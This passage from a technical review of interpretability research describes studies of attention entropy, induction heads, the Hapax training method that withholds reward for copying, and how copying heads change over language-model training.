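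This is good evidence that sharpness alone isn't enough. A head can satisfy the penalty by attending to any one or two positions, including the first token. Early sharpening may slow learning, because the training update to a position's attention score is proportional to the attention it already receives. A head that settles on the wrong position early therefore gets little signal from the right one.

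A separate experiment could test whether sharpness is necessary by transferring the pretrained heads and penalising them for low entropy. The study did not run this experiment.

*Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention* (2025) reports a more favourable result with a different penalty, which applies only to excess entropy and improved the perplexity of GPT-2-type models by up to 20 per cent. Each head has its own learned penalty strength, and some versions also adjust the softmax temperature. Heads in early layers became sharper, the broadest heads disappeared, and the heads' roles overlapped less.

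The two results are compatible. Pushing three chosen heads to a fixed entropy fails to teach a model one particular search, but discouraging very broad attention throughout a model may still help it predict text. It is unclear whether the improvement comes from sharper attention or from greater variety among heads. The 20 per cent figure is also the best case rather than the typical one.

Supplying the right attention pattern has a much larger effect than supplying a merely sharp one. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer model with eight heads on an artificial task in which each of 16 output bits depends on whether three particular input bits contain an even or odd number of 1s. The model learned in sudden steps, one output bit at a time. At one of these steps, the attention entropy of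 two heads fell sharply as they moved from nearly uniform attention to the three relevant inputs.

When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The correct pattern isn't even especially sharp, since an even spread over three of 16 inputs has a normalised entropy of 0.40. (They averaged the attention maps before computing entropy, which does little harm here because the relevant positions are the same in every example.)

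Patterns of intermediate sharpness were the hardest to learn. Models could always learn very sparse and very dense patterns, but those in between became harder as the input grew, and with 32 input bits the models failed to learn them.

### When copying appears

Baherwani and colleagues looked for similar jumps in Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each of five sizes, they had ten models with different random starting weights, and copies of each model saved throughout training. They searched for the first saved copy of each model that completed a repeated sequence with the right token.

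All ten models learned the task at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, but some smaller models never did. The time taken to learn it varied widely, although larger models tended to learn earlier. In the run that the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then jumped between two saved copies of the model. Chance differences in the starting weights therefore affect when copying appears and, in small models, whether it appears at all. Similar chance effects may explain the erratic result for STACK with all weights transferred, which averaged 55.2 per cent on HAYSTACK with a standard deviation of 39.3 points.

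To find out what had changed at the jump, they recorded each head's attention pattern in the first successful checkpoint and imposed it on the checkpoint just before. They selected the 16 heads whose patterns most increased the probability of the correct token. Imposing all 16 patterns together recovered most of the improvement. Two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention, one to a previous-token pattern and the other to a copying pattern, which together make up an induction circuit.

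Only the attention weights changed in this experiment, so the earlier model could already write roughly the right information once its heads attended to the right places. Attention was the missing part, at least over the last stretch of training before the jump. The size of the effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers appear to have selected the heads on the same prompt they used to measure it. Because the experiment changed whole attention patterns, it also does not separate the benefit of attending to the right position from the benefit of attending sharply.

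### Training without a reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* introduces Hapax, a training method that removes the incentive to copy, and examines what happens to the heads. The name comes from the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but its prediction of a token doesn't count towards the loss if that token followed the same previous token earlier in the context. For example, if "Marta Kowalska" has already appeared, the prediction of "Kowalska" after the next "Marta" doesn't count. This rule excluded 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

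Hapax never rewards the exact copying that induction heads do, and often penalises it. Suppose "Marta" appears again and the next word is "Nowak". The pair "Marta Nowak" is new, so this prediction counts towards the loss, and a head that promotes "Kowalska" makes the loss worse. The same is true wherever a prediction counts, because Hapax excludes any token that an induction head could have copied correctly.

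The researchers trained two billion-parameter models, one with Hapax and one with ordinary training, and tested them on repeated sequences of 25 random tokens. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower in relative terms. A control run ruled out the smaller number of scored tokens as the cause. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7 per cent with ordinary training, 93.5 per cent when the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random, and 13.3 per cent with Hapax.

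The Hapax model still did some copying, and this seems to have increased later in training. If the ordinary model's accuracy stayed near 94 per cent, a fall of 66 per cent puts the Hapax model at about 32 per cent by the end, well above its level at step 5,000.

Induction heads were rarer and weaker in the Hapax model. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, and many scores rose suddenly and then declined. Only one head reached that score in the Hapax model, and the change was gradual. In two further pairs of runs with different starting weights, ordinary training produced 8 and 9 such heads, while Hapax training produced 1 and 2.

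Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six in the Hapax model lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. This would be expected if the training penalises copying, because a head that finds the earlier match is still useful for identifying a token that is sure to be wrong. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small also suppresses the recurring content it finds.

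Another reason the pattern survives seems to be that heads have some tendency towards it from the start. The researchers took a partly trained model and inserted the output of one of its early layers, which had a strong previous-token head, into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three strongest prefix matchers in the finished Hapax model were among the heads whose scores rose. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, so they can develop without any reward for copying. Later heads can then use the information they supply.

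### Other learning from context

The Hapax model could still learn from examples in its prompt when the prompt did not contain the answer to copy. The researchers tested 34 such tasks, including translating words, forming plurals and naming capital cities, with five examples in each prompt. They also tested a stricter version of Hapax that treats similar tokens as repeats and excludes 52.5 per cent of the training tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

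| Test | Ordinary training | Hapax | Stricter Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| All 34 tasks, no example shares the answer | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |
| Plurals, past tenses, synonyms and antonyms | 30.3 | 39.8 | 18.3 |
| Translation into English | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Classifying or answering questions about passages | 39.2 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, no example shares the answer | 4.7 | 18.1 | 1.1 |

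The first row favours models that copy. In tasks with only a few possible answers, such as judging whether a text is positive, one of the examples often has the right label, and a model can answer correctly by repeating it. The second row penalises copying, because repeating a label from the examples is always wrong. The rows on word forms and translation give a cleaner comparison, since answers rarely recur in those tasks and the two kinds of prompt give nearly identical results. The Hapax model did better on both tasks, though translation accuracy was very low.

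The Hapax model did much worse than the ordinary model on tasks that do require copying from the prompt. When asked to pick the first of five listed words, it was right 17.1 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for the ordinary model. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Hapax scored 25.2 per cent on the 34 tasks, compared with 23.0 per cent for ordinary training.

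The stricter version roughly halved the average score on the 34 tasks. It reduced repetition of random sequences further, by 89 per cent relative to the ordinary model, but it also excluded more than half the training tokens, so the weaker task results may come from the reduced training rather than the loss of copying.

These findings weaken Olsson and colleagues' case that induction heads are the source of most in-context learning. Their measure, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, rose suddenly in the ordinary model but worsened over training in the Hapax model. When the researchers restricted it to tokens that a model could not have copied, the sudden rise disappeared, and the Hapax model did slightly better than the ordinary one. The original measure therefore seems to track copying more than other ways of using context.

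The study didn't measure attention entropy. The drop in high prefix-matching scores implies that fewer heads attend sharply to a match, but the other heads could attend just as sharply to other tokens.

### Penalising the attention pattern

Before settling on Hapax, the researchers tried to prevent copying by suppressing induction heads directly. They added the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the loss, so that training would lower it. When they calculated the score on random sequences, the model learned to avoid prefix matching there but kept doing it in natural text. When they calculated it on the training text, the scores fell on both kinds of text, but the model still copied by reading from neighbouring positions.

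In "Marta Kowalska left", for example, a previous-token head stores the identity of "Kowalska" at the position of "left", so a later head can attend to "left" and still copy the surname. The later head needs a key that matches the token two positions back instead of one. Its attention could be just as sharp as an ordinary induction head's.

Resetting the heads failed too. In a model with 160 million parameters, the researchers randomised the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3. Training then produced about three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as without intervention. When they also reset the optimiser's record of recent updates for those heads, training stalled and the scores of all the heads rose. The model seems to learn some way to copy as long as the text rewards copying, so the researchers changed the reward instead.

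*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits to penalising attention. Its prompts define endings for made-up words and then ask for a new combination. For example, a prompt may define "-or" as the ending for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many", and show "big one zud = zud-or-um". The right answer for "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending from the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

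One experiment trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, further with a penalty on ten heads that favoured the copied answer. The penalty reduced their attention from the answer position to the misleading ending, here "-um", almost to zero. This shifted the balance between the two answers, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Blocking all heads from attending to the misleading ending still had a larger effect than blocking them from attending to the word that indicated "many", so the ten heads were not the only route by which the ending influenced the answer. The same penalty on ten random heads had no noticeable effect.

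### The rise and fall of copying heads

Yang and colleagues used the same task to study how the role of copying heads changes over a long training run. In each OLMo-2-7B checkpoint they examined, they found the five heads that most directly favoured the copied answer over the correct one, and the five that did the reverse. The table gives the heads' contributions in nats of log-odds, so 0.7 nats roughly doubles the odds of the favoured answer.

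| Training tokens | Contribution of copy-favouring heads | Contribution of correct-favouring heads |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 0.71 (the peak) | near 0 |
| 336 billion | below 0.10 | near 0 |
| 630 billion | mostly 0.02 to 0.05 from here on | 0.30 |
| 3.57 trillion | | 0.83 |

The direct contribution of copying heads therefore peaked very early and had almost vanished long before the model's accuracy on the task rose above chance, at about 1.5 trillion tokens. The timing for individual heads is uncertain, however. When the researchers swapped the prompts used to select heads with those used to measure them, the second group overtook the first at 1.68 trillion tokens instead of 630 billion.

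The copying heads still mattered after their direct contribution faded. Between 168 billion and about 1 trillion tokens, silencing them shifted the log-odds towards the correct answer by at least 0.7 nats, and the effect was as large at the end of that period as at the start. Most of their later influence must therefore have passed through other parts of the model. The rise and fall accurately describes what these heads write directly to the output, but it would be a misleading measure of their importance. It also doesn't track individual heads, because the researchers selected the heads afresh in each saved copy of the model.

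They chose these heads by their effect on the answer and did not track their entropy, so it is unknown whether the heads' attention broadened as their direct contribution fell. There is a related hint in the Hapax study's ordinary model, where many heads' prefix-matching scores also peaked early and then fell, so these heads later gave less of their attention to the match on random repeats.

A final experiment suggests why a model might benefit from relying less on copying. Yang and colleagues took the 16 heads with the highest induction scores in Pythia-2.8B and replaced their outputs at the answer position with those from other prompts. When given the preceding part of the word, the model then chose the correct final ending for new combinations in 49 per cent of cases, up from 18 per cent. Its accuracy on combinations already shown in the prompt fell from 81 to 56 per cent. The induction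 heads had therefore helped when the model could copy the answer, but interfered when it had to apply a rule. Replacing their outputs did not enable the model to apply the rule reliably, as it still wrote the whole correct form for a new combination in only 11 per cent of cases.
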